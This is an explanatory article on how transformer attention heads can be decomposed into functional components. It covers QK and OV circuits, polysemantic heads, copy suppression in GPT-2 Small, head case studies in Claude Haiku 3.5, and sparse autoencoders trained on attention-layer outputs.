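# How transformer attention heads decompose into separable functional components

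## Attention heads and the reasons for splitting them

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. An attention layer moves information from one position to another, and it consists of several attention heads that run in parallel.

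Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, have usually studied attention one head at a time. This is a sensible place to start, since each head has its own weights and its own visible pattern of attention. But nothing in training forces a head to do only one job, so whether each head performs a single computation is an empirical question. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe heads, neurons and whole layers as obvious candidates for a network's basic parts, but ones that often fail to match any single interpretable computation.

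### What one head computes

Take the text "Harry Potter put down his wand. Harry" and consider one head at the last token. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head has four weight matrices, and three of them turn residual-stream vectors into much shorter ones, called queries, keys and values:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query comes from the position that receives information, here the second "Harry". Keys and values come from the positions it can draw on, namely itself and all earlier ones. Each of these short vectors has $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers, while the residual stream has $d_{\text{model}}$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies small models in which a layer typically has 12 heads of 64 dimensions each and the residual stream has 768.

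The head gives every available position a score, the dot product of query and key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The division goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. Without it, dot-product attention did worse than a rival form of attention when the vectors were long. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

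$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

Scores of 3, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The positions compete, so a higher score for one of them takes weight from all the others. Finally the head $h$ adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and its fourth matrix, $W_O$, carries the sum back to full size and into the residual stream:

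$$o_i^h = W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h v_j^h, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h o_i^h$$

If the head at the second "Harry" attends mostly to "Potter", it adds a transformed copy of the representation at "Potter", and later layers can use that copy to predict that "Potter" comes next.

The 2017 paper presented the last step differently. It stacked the results of all the heads and multiplied the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that cutting this matrix into blocks, one per head, gives exactly the sum above, so the heads of a layer work independently and their outputs add. That is an algebraic fact about any such layer, trained or untrained. It leaves open whether a given behaviour of the model belongs to one term of the sum or to several. (The formulas also leave out biases, position encoding and layer normalisation, a rescaling before each layer. Most of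 the normalisation folds into the neighbouring weights, apart from a scale factor that varies with the input.)

### QK circuit, OV circuit and rank

Substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the formulas makes all three disappear:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \quad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

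$W_{QK}$ is the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_{OV}$ is its OV circuit, which determines what the head moves from the attended token. Only these products affect the model's output. Stretching or rotating all of a head's keys and applying the matching inverse to its queries leaves every attention score unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any particular number in a key to mean anything.

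Both circuits are large matrices of low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. In a model with a 768-dimensional residual stream and 64-dimensional heads, $W_{OV}$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, but $W_V$ first reduces each token's vector to 64 numbers. The output of $W_O$ is then a combination of its 64 columns, so the rank of $W_{OV}$ cannot exceed 64. The QK circuit has the same limit because its score is a sum of 64 products, each multiplying a linear function of the receiving token's vector by a linear function of the attended token's vector. In general, neither circuit can have a rank above $d_{\text{head}}$.

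A head that writes to 64 directions uses only a small part of a 768-dimensional residual stream, so different heads can write to separate parts without interfering with one another. Sixty-four directions still give a head room for several unrelated functions, whereas a single MLP neuron has only one output direction.

An attention head's QK circuit depends on the attended token and the receiving token, and its OV circuit depends on the attended token and the output, but no part of the head depends on all three together. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in trained one-layer models. A second head would let the layer separate the two correct phrases.

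All of the nonlinearity in a head is in the attention weights, so a researcher who records those weights on one run and holds them fixed on the next can study the head as a purely linear function. Several methods for tracing a model's computation rely on this, but they do not explain the attention pattern itself.

### The roles that earlier work gave to heads

From 2021 onwards researchers named a number of heads after what they did in particular tests. Elhage and colleagues described previous-token and induction heads, and He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, looked for most of the same cast again with a newer method. Six names recur:

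- A previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it.
- An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it: "Harry Potter … Harry" leads to "Potter".
- A successor head raises the next item in an ordered series, "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "2" after "1".
- A name mover head copies the right name to the end of a sentence, as with "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".
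- A copy suppression head attends to a word that appeared earlier and makes its repetition less likely.
- An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, on which a head puts most of its weight when it has nothing else to attend to.

Most of these labels come from text that brings out the behaviour, such as repeated sequences or sentences with two names. They describe well what a head does on such text, but surveys of heads on ordinary text have found that many do other things as well.

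### Polysemanticity and superposition

The vocabulary for this problem comes from work on neurons. Its basic term is "feature", a direction in activation space that represents one recognisable property of the text, such as "this sentence is in French" or "the current token is a surname". The further an activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that pushing the activation along the direction should change the model's behaviour to match.

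Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, although early researchers hoped that each neuron would correspond to just one. He et al. cite neurons that respond to a mixture of things, including academic citations and Korean text.

One explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. For example, a flat plane has room for only two perpendicular arrows, but it can hold five arrows, one for each feature, spaced 72 degrees apart. If only one of the five features is usually present at a time, the vector will still show clearly which one it is. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes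 polysemanticity, which can be observed in a neuron, from superposition, which is a possible cause of it. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to give every feature its own.

Heads can be polysemantic too. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper about a tool for inspecting heads, describes one in Claude Haiku 3.5 that does three unrelated things. It links the two parts of a year (from "776" back to "1" in 1776), links the pieces of a long word (from "ability" back to "interpret"), and links each line break to an earlier one.

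The comparison between heads and neurons fails in one respect because they differ in rank. A neuron adds the same direction to the residual stream whatever activates it. If it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them, which already amounts to superposition. A head can write its year-related output in one direction and its word-related output in another, so later layers can distinguish them from this head alone. As Luger and colleagues argue, a head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. They have not determined whether their own example involves superposition.

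Attention superposition is the hypothesis that an attention layer performs more computations than it has heads by spreading them over shared heads. If it holds, He and colleagues expect a single computation to extend over several heads and a single head to contain parts of several computations. A toy model with five computations on two heads shows that this is possible, but findings for real models conflict. About a quarter of the components that He and colleagues extracted extend over several heads by their measure. A year later, Luger and colleagues suspected that such cases exist but knew of no confirmed one. The difference is partly due to standards. Luger and colleagues require a behaviour that is hard to make out in any one head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together, which is much stricter than finding that several heads contribute.

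### Two ways for a head to be the wrong unit

An attention head may have several functions. Its name then describes only one of them, and an experiment on the whole head combines their effects. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains that researchers who switch off a head disrupt all its functions at once, so they learn that the head matters but not which function mattered.

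A head may also do only part of a computation. Its attention pattern is then a poor guide to that computation, because other heads do the rest and unrelated work in the same head interferes. This is a bigger problem for anyone tracing the computation step by step, because the step does not happen in any single place.

A single head is the wrong unit of analysis only when its contribution makes no sense apart from those of other heads. For example, an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which writes into each position what the preceding token was. The induction head's keys pick up that information, which lets it find the token after the earlier "Harry". The two heads work together, but we can describe what each does separately.

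Splitting can also go too far. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are single units that need many dimensions, and a method that allows only one output direction per component will break these units into pieces. One of their examples is succession, where going from "Monday" to "Tuesday" and from "1" to "2" may be one operation with many possible outputs.

### Methods and measures

Sparse dictionary learning approximates a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An activation $a$ is approximated as $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions and $z$ holds their weights, nearly all of them zero. For example, the activation at the token "Potter" might be a large multiple of a "surname" direction plus a small multiple of a "fantasy novel" direction.

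A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that does this quickly. One half, the encoder, computes $z$ from $a$, and the other half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as $\hat{a}$. The standard version trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

For an activation of 768 numbers, the dictionary might hold 6,144 features, with thirty in use at any one token. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. If the original is (3, 4) and the reconstruction is (3, 3), the error is 1, or 4% of the original's squared length of 25.

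The other term keeps down the number of active features, which is measured by L0, the average number active per token. If three tokens use 20, 30 and 40 features, L0 is 30. Training cannot minimise L0 directly, because a count gives no useful gradient, so the loss penalises the total size of the activations instead. This penalty also makes features that are clearly present come out too weak. A popular alternative, the Top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. Lowering L0 tends to raise reconstruction error, and vice versa, so a low figure for one means little without the other.

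An SAE reconstructs an existing activation vector from a few active features, whereas a transcoder uses a few active features to predict a layer's output from its input. An SAE on an MLP's output might show that "basketball" is present after "Michael Jordan". A transcoder on the same MLP would have to produce "basketball" from the features for the name, so it shows what the output depends on. This is harder for attention, because the output at one position depends on inputs at many others. Low-Rank Sparse Attention, a method from He and colleagues, addresses this by replacing the attention layer with thousands of small learned units called Lorsa heads.

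Ablation tests whether a part of the model matters by removing it or overwriting it, for example with zeros, and measuring how much worse the output gets. Ablating the induction heads makes the model much worse at continuing "Harry" with "Potter". A large drop in performance is evidence that the part matters, but a small drop doesn't show that it is unimportant, because another head may attend to the same token and supply the same information.

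Path patching limits the test to chosen paths through the network. A researcher runs the sentence about Mary and John, runs it again with other names, and puts one head's output from the second run into the first. The change can affect the prediction only along the chosen paths, and everything else stays as it was in the first run. If "Mary" becomes less likely when the only open path leads directly to the output, the head was contributing the name directly. He et al. use a version that ablates a Lorsa head and lets the effect pass through the residual stream and the MLPs but not through other attention.

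### Kinds of evidence

The easiest way to gather evidence about heads is to observe them directly. Researchers run a model on a large sample of ordinary text, collect the cases where a head is most active, and sort them. They found the three jobs of the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 this way. The method works best in early layers, where the tokens themselves usually explain the attention. It is badly suited to finding a computation that no single head displays.

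Learned dictionaries (SAEs and replacement layers) can in principle expose both kinds of mismatch between heads and functions. But their components belong to a second network, which can closely reproduce a layer's output through different internal steps. A decomposition can therefore score well on reconstruction and still be unfaithful, meaning its parts don't match what the original model computes.

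Decompositions of scores and weights stay closer to the original model. Some write an attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Parameter decomposition splits the weight matrices into rank-one subcomponents, which Bushnaq and colleagues find typically span several heads in attention layers. Both approaches depend on the researcher's choices, since the pairs depend on which features one starts from and the subcomponents on what the training procedure rewards.

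Researchers can test all these methods on known behaviours. Induction, succession, attention sinks and the two-name sentences already have detailed explanations in terms of heads, so a new decomposition can be compared with those explanations case by case. If the two disagree, the older explanation may be wrong, and deciding between them requires intervening on the original model.

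## What single heads do across ordinary text

The best evidence that a head can be a natural unit comes from head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads that OpenAI released in 2019. Numbering starts at zero, so this head is in the eleventh layer. It makes the correct name less likely in sentences with two names, and the correct continuation less likely in repeated strings of random tokens. Either result alone suggests that the head harms the model's predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained both as instances of one behaviour, which also accounts for most of what the head does on ordinary web text.

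### Copy suppression in one head

Given the text "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers favour repeating "love". In a behaviour called copy suppression, head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the score of "love" as the next token, which leaves more probability for "war".

To see how much of the head's effect follows this pattern, McDougall and colleagues replaced its output with its average over many texts and examined the 5% of predictions that worsened most. These predictions accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of the cases they sampled, the head had attended mainly to a word that the model was about to repeat and had lowered that word's score.

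The head's weights fit this account. When the head attends to a token, its OV circuit mostly lowers that token's score. For 84.7% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten whose scores fall most, and many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". In the QK circuit, the best match for a predicted token is that same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. The match was much weaker when the query contained the current token instead of the predicted one. This suggests that the head does more than match similar vectors, which might otherwise explain the result because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output.

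The main test removed everything from the head except copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues kept its output only from attended tokens that the model strongly predicted would come next, and they kept only the part of that output that lowers the attended token's own score. Let $D_{\text{removed}}$ be the average change in the model's predictions after averaging away the head's direct effect on the output, and $D_{\text{kept}}$ the average change when copy suppression alone remains. Then

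$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

KL divergence measures the change, and is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For example, if the change were 0.100 without the head and 0.023 with copy suppression alone, copy suppression would account for 77% of the head's effect. The actual result was 76.9%.

That figure depends heavily on the measure. When measured by training loss instead, copy suppression explains 82% of the head's average benefit but only 45% of its effect on individual predictions, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. Head 10.7 scored highest on the test, but the test is lenient, since many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50%. A stricter version that recomputed the head's attention using only how strongly the model predicted each word in the text recovered just 25% of the effect.

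Part of the problem was that the definition of copying was too narrow. The head may suppress "prison" after "prisons", or "wrapping" after "Wrap". Once the researchers allowed for related word forms and fitted two adjustments for each token, the stricter test recovered 61%. They write that the head clearly has other important functions. Yet in 39 of the 57 worst failures it attended most to a capitalised word, which looks more like copy suppression that the test missed than a different function. Copy suppression is evidently the head's main role, but these figures don't show how much of its behaviour serves other functions.

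### A survey of all 144 heads

Heads like 10.7 seem to be the exception. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, went through every head in GPT-2 Small. For each layer they trained an SAE on the outputs of its 12 heads, laid end to end. A feature's direction in this space therefore has 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. If $d_{i,k}$ is head $k$'s slice of feature $i$, the head's share of the feature is

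$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

In a layer with only three heads and slices of length 6, 1 and 1, the first head's share would be 75%.

For each head, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features with the largest share, read the texts on which these were most active, and looked for a common theme. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads, about 90%, had unrelated features among their ten, so the researchers concluded that these heads perform at least two different tasks. Early layers dealt mostly with single tokens and short phrases, middle layers with more abstract matters such as reasoning and justification, and the last layer largely with grammatical adjustments.

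The top features of one of these heads, 10.2, suggested two jobs: repeating a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and continuing the random characters at the end of a web address. To check this without relying on the SAE, the researchers wrote artificial texts for each job and ablated the heads of that layer one at a time. Removing head 10.2 reduced the model's performance most on both jobs.

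The method can show that a head has several jobs more reliably than it can show that a head has only one, because a head with ten related features may have other jobs further down the list. But an SAE can also split one behaviour into features that look unrelated, and one author judged all 144 heads by eye. The 90% figure is best read as a rough estimate for one small model.

A later paper by He et al. cites an earlier write-up of the survey for "failed interpretation attempts for more than 90% heads", a claim that neither version makes, and uses it as evidence for attention superposition. The annotator could usually interpret the features and found that they indicated more than one job. A head that no one can interpret might hold a fragment of a larger computation, but a head with two identifiable jobs gives much less reason to think so.

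*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) also suggests that many heads are readable. The study used the language model GPT-4o to describe how each head in two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, maps tokens to other tokens, based on the head's weights. GPT-4o found a pattern in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, such as mapping a day to its month or "water" to "Water". In the early and last layers, it found one in 20% to 60% of heads. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether a pattern was present. A head with one recognisable pattern can have others, so these results are compatible with the 90% estimate.

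Even a head that seems to have a single task can be described wrongly. The GPT-2 Small survey listed head 1.5 under "succession or pairs". *The self hating attention head*, a later study, found that the head follows a broader rule. Each token attends to other tokens of the same kind, such as "cat" to "dog" or "Monday" to "Friday", but not to itself or to copies of itself. If the text contains nothing else of the same kind, the token attends to the first token in the text.

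The study traced this to the QK circuit. The head's score for two tokens $x$ and $y$ is close to a sum over fixed directions $p_m$, each with a weight $\lambda_m$ that may be negative:

$$s(x, y) \approx \sum_m \lambda_m (p_m \cdot x)(p_m \cdot y)$$

Suppose one direction represents "animal" and has weight 1, while another separates cats from dogs and has weight −1. If "cat" is (3, 2) and "dog" is (3, −2), then "cat" scores 9 + 4 = 13 with "dog" but only 9 − 4 = 5 with itself. In the real head, 33 of the 64 weights are negative, and shrinking or reversing those negative weights made tokens score higher with themselves without disturbing the categories. The study supports the view that the head does one thing, at least in its attention, but it did not examine what the head then writes.

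### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, heads appear to take on more functions as models grow, which would make GPT-2 Small an easy case. The published case studies for HeadVis, Anthropic's tool from May 2026, cover too few heads to settle this, but they examine heads in a much more capable model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and go into more detail than a survey can. Besides a head that performs a loose form of induction, Luger and colleagues examined three others, with very different results.

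The first is the early-layer head that links the parts of a year, the pieces of a long word and successive line breaks. Previous work called it a line-width head because it computes the width of a line from the line breaks, with help from heads in the layer before. The three behaviours involve different kinds of token, but the head might represent them in the same way, which would make them a single behaviour.

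Luger and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs on which it had the largest effect, and plotted each set along its first few components. Years, word pieces and line breaks formed separate clusters in all three plots. The three behaviours also covered most of the examples they saw, so they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

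They use PCA to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. A high-variance direction may have no effect on the attention score, and two behaviours may differ only in directions that the plot leaves out. A more direct test would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output.

Even the year behaviour, a clear case, has a cutoff that neither the head's attention patterns nor the features behind individual examples had revealed. The tokeniser splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit number, and all the examples suggested that the head handles the whole range. But when Luger and colleagues put years one at a time into a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

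The second head's name is too narrow. Earlier work found that it picks out the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activate it most are multiple-choice questions. PCA didn't help because the head's queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues instead examined the features that contribute to the head's scores and outputs, and found a common pattern. The head attends from a position where the model is about to mention something to a position the model has marked as relevant, and copies the information stored there. It does this for the answer to a question, a label in a sentiment classifier and speakers in a dialogue.

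These cases use different features, so the head might have one behaviour or many similar-looking ones. To find out which, the researchers passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key weights, then did the same with other features. The closest results came from other features that mark content as relevant, even though these were nearly perpendicular to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream. The head's key weights therefore map these features to similar vectors. For the line-width head, the same procedure with a year feature found only other year features.

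Luger and colleagues suspect that the answer-selection head is monosemantic, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is such a loose description that it is hard to say what would count as an exception.

The third head is in a middle layer, and its most frequent tokens are names of places, people and teams. Its attention on ordinary text made little sense at first. In one passage, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. Luger and colleagues guessed that the head avoids attending from one thing to another that belongs with it. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as "all cities in" some country, although one is elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's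 own cities.

The geometry of queries and keys explains the result. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular to −1 for opposite. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had an average similarity of 0.17. Applying the head's query and key weights changed this to −0.47, while the similarity to foreign cities was close to zero. The head therefore lowers the attention scores of the country's own cities, and the softmax leaves more of the weight for the foreign city, even though the head does not particularly favour it. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

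On ordinary text the pattern is much less consistent. Some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and others link places in the same region with no odd one out. In a text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" put 87% of its attention on an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, and the later head was responding to that information. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to 8%, as same-set suppression predicts. But the median for 51 other African countries was only 27%, so a mismatch between countries can't fully explain the original 87%.

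The 98% therefore measures how reliably the head behaves on sentences designed to bring out one mechanism. Unlike the 76.9% for copy suppression, it doesn't measure how much of what the head does on ordinary text comes from that mechanism.

### Several behaviours without superposition

The line-width head does three unrelated things, but this alone is no evidence of superposition. Suppose, for example, that the residual stream has three dimensions, and a head writes (2, 0, 0) when it links the parts of a year and (0, 3, 0) when it links the pieces of a word. A later layer that reads the first number gets 2 for the year and 0 for the word, while a layer that reads the second gets 0 for the year and 3 for the word. Each layer can use one behaviour and ignore the other from this head's output alone.

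A single MLP neuron doing the same two jobs would always write along one direction, say (1, 1, 0). With an activation of 2 for the year and 3 for the word, it would write (2, 2, 0) and (3, 3, 0). Whichever direction a later layer reads, these outputs differ only in strength, so the layer can't tell a strong response to a year from an ordinary response to a word. A second neuron could fix this by writing (2, −2, 0) for years only. The total would then be (4, 0, 0) for the year and (3, 3, 0) for the word, and a layer that subtracts the second number from the first would get 4 and 0. But "year" would then depend on a combination of neurons, which is superposition.

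A head has only one set of attention weights at each position, so its behaviours can interfere with each other even when their outputs are separate. If a token's query matched a year key and a word key equally well, each key would get half the weight and both outputs would shrink. The clusters in the line-width head's queries and keys suggest that it mostly avoids such conflicts.

Even if nine in ten heads in GPT-2 Small do several jobs, each job could still lie entirely within one head. Polysemantic heads, which He et al. list among their evidence for attention superposition, therefore don't by themselves show that any job is spread across heads.

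### What watching a head leaves out

Rare behaviours are easy to miss. If one in a thousand of a head's strong responses belongs to a particular job, a researcher who reads a hundred at random has about a 90% chance of missing it. Sorting by strength can make this worse. For the answer-selection head, multiple-choice questions never reached the top of the list. Anyone can now look for more cases on the website Neuronpedia, where Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced pages for over 36,000 heads in 37 models. The site's search ranks heads by measures such as an induction score, so it works best for behaviours that researchers already know how to measure.

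An attention pattern also doesn't show whether the model uses what the head moves. Ablating the head can help show this, particularly when each of its jobs is tested on separate texts, as Kissane and colleagues did for head 10.2. But other heads may compensate. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main name mover heads in GPT-2 Small, later heads made up part of the loss. Head 10.7 and a similar head accounted for 39% of that compensation, because they had less copying to suppress and so suppressed less.

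Head 10.7 improves the model's predictions on average, but it worsens nearly as many as it improves. Most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions, so a few striking examples of useful behaviour are a poor guide to a head's overall value.

Competition among keys is even harder to see, and Luger and colleagues could not observe it because they studied one pair of tokens at a time. Suppose a head gives token A a score of 5, token B a score of 2 and the first token a score of 0. With A present, B gets about 5% of the weight. Without A, it gets 88%, although its own score hasn't changed. This competition lets a head implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B". Head 1.5 in GPT-2 Small appears to have such a rule, since it attends to the first token when no token of the right kind is present. Luger and colleagues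 do not know how common these rules are.

Finally, a head may look meaningless because its output only makes sense when added to that of other heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 conference paper, studied small transformers trained on artificial sequences whose correct computation is known in advance. The task required several independent calculations, each with its own part of the residual stream. Some heads specialised in one calculation, but others shared a calculation or contributed to several. Even where individual attention patterns could not be interpreted, the heads together could carry out exactly the computation that theory predicted. The researchers could see this only after combining each head's attention with what it wrote and adding up the results.

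## Sparse dictionaries trained on attention outputs

Kissane and colleagues trained each sparse autoencoder on the outputs of a whole attention layer, rather than a single head, so that it could find results to which several heads contribute. They did this for GPT-2 Small (the model in their survey), a two-layer model called GELU-2L, and Google's Gemma-2B.

### From head outputs to features

The SAE takes each head's attention-weighted average of values, before $W_O$ carries it into the residual stream. For head $h$ at token position $i$, this average is

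$$r^h = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, v^h_j$$

The input $a$ concatenates these averages into a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. Kissane and colleagues expect the same features before and after $W_O$ because it is a linear map, but each head has its own slice of the vector only before $W_O$.

Written out for each feature $m$, the encoder and the decoder are

$$z_m = \text{ReLU}(w_m \cdot a + b_m), \qquad \hat{a} = \sum_m z_m d_m + b$$

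ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which leaves most features inactive. The direction $w_m$ that detects a feature can differ from the direction $d_m$ that reconstructs it.

For GPT-2 Small and GELU-2L, the researchers followed a recipe that Anthropic published in 2023. It uses the standard SAE loss and requires every direction $d_m$ to have length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve an activation and double the length of its direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged but halve the penalty on that activation. For Gemma-2B, they used a later version of the loss.

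Most of the GPT-2 Small dictionaries have 24,576 features, 32 times the dimension of their input. Each took one night to train on a single GPU. The training texts were only 128 tokens long, so the training data included no attention over longer distances.

### Reconstruction and interpretability

To test a reconstruction, Kissane and colleagues put it in place of the real activation and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They compared this with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

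$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

If the model's loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.5 when the attention outputs are replaced with zeros, and rises to only 3.1 when they are replaced with the SAE's reconstructions, the SAE recovers 80% of the difference. Two of the researchers also judged 30 randomly chosen features per layer. They counted a feature as interpretable if they saw a clear pattern in its 20 strongest examples and in a sample of weaker ones.

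| Model | Layers | Active features (L0) | Loss recovered | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L | last of 2 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small | all 12 | 3 to 21 | 76% to 99% | 60% to 97%, average 80% |
| Gemma-2B | one | 90 | 75% | 66% |

These figures show that at most a few dozen features can describe much of what an attention layer in GPT-2 Small contributes at a given token, and that people can usually interpret these features. The result for Gemma-2B is weaker, but it comes from one layer and a different loss function, so it is weak evidence of how the method scales.

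The loss percentages are easy to overrate because their baseline replaces a layer's output with zeros, a harsh intervention that makes any reconstruction look good by comparison. The percentages also can't be compared across different parts of a model. If zeroing one attention layer raises the loss by 0.05, an SAE that recovers 80% still raises it by 0.01. If zeroing the residual stream raises the loss by 7, an SAE that recovers 99% still raises it by 0.07, seven times as much. Kissane and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the raw losses too.

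The interpretability figures come from small samples. The lowest-scoring layer in GPT-2 Small scored 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 77%. The figures also exclude "dead" features, which did not activate on any of 100,000 inputs.

### Tracing a feature to heads and tokens

An SAE feature on its own is a property of the whole layer. Direct feature attribution, which Kissane and colleagues introduced for these SAEs, finds the heads and tokens that activated it in a particular text. It relies on the input being a sum. If $w_m^h$ is the part of the encoder direction that lines up with head $h$, the feature's value before the ReLU is

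$$w_m \cdot a + b_m \;=\; b_m + \sum_h w_m^h \cdot r^h \;=\; b_m + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\bigl(w_m^h \cdot v^h_j\bigr)$$

Each term in the last sum belongs to one head and one attended token. It equals the attention the token received times how well the token's value vector matches the feature. Together with the constant $b_m$, the terms add up exactly to the value being decomposed.

Take a layer with two heads, A and B, at the last token of "Harry Potter … Harry", and a feature for "'Potter' comes next". Suppose head A puts weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on the first "Harry", "Potter" and the second "Harry", and their values match the feature with scores of 1, 6 and 1. Head B has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of −1, 2 and −1. Multiplying each weight by its score gives:

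| | first "Harry" | "Potter" | second "Harry" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Head B | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Total | −0.4 | 5.4 | −0.1 | 4.9 |

With a constant of −0.9, the feature's activation is 4.0. Nearly all of it comes from head A's attention to "Potter". If the constant were −6, the contributions in the table would be the same, but the total would be −1.1 and the ReLU would make the activation zero.

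The head shares in the survey of GPT-2 Small come from the decoder's weights and are the same for every text. Direct feature attribution varies with the text, so it can show that different heads activate the same feature in different texts.

### Families of features

In all three models, Kissane and colleagues found features for induction, for local context and for the general topic of a text. They studied one feature of each kind closely in GELU-2L.

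The induction feature indicates that "board" should come next because it followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It stayed inactive after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", although the model confidently predicted "board" there. When the researchers added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence, the feature became active. A single induction head accounted for 94% of the variance in its activation. Removing the feature increased the loss, and 82% of the total increase came from predictions where "board" was correct. At low activations, the feature also responded to other text, so the evidence there is less clear.

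The local-context feature is active in questions that begin with "Which", and it makes a question mark more likely. Three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the feature's variance, and most of the information came from "Which" tokens. An SAE trained on a single head would have found only part of this feature. The topic feature is active in texts about pets. One head contributes most to this feature by attending to earlier words such as "dog" and "veterinary".

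GPT-2 Small also has features for repeated tokens, successors, names and copy suppression, and their main heads are the ones earlier studies had linked to these behaviours. A less expected feature predicts "half" in phrases such as "two and a half". It requires both a number and the word "and", a combination that Kissane and colleagues would have expected an MLP to detect.

The "board" feature belongs to a large family. The researchers selected 586 features in GELU-2L that depend mainly on the same induction head and tested whether each became active only when its token had followed the current token earlier in the text. Of these, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features that depend on other heads. The head may well apply the same rule to every token, but the SAE needs a separate feature for each because a feature has only one output direction. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so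 a complete set would need a very large dictionary.

Features can also suggest experiments that don't depend on the SAE. Kissane and colleagues used them to find that two induction heads in GPT-2 Small need repeated passages of different lengths, and that the word "and" matters in the sentences with two names.

### Following a feature back through the model

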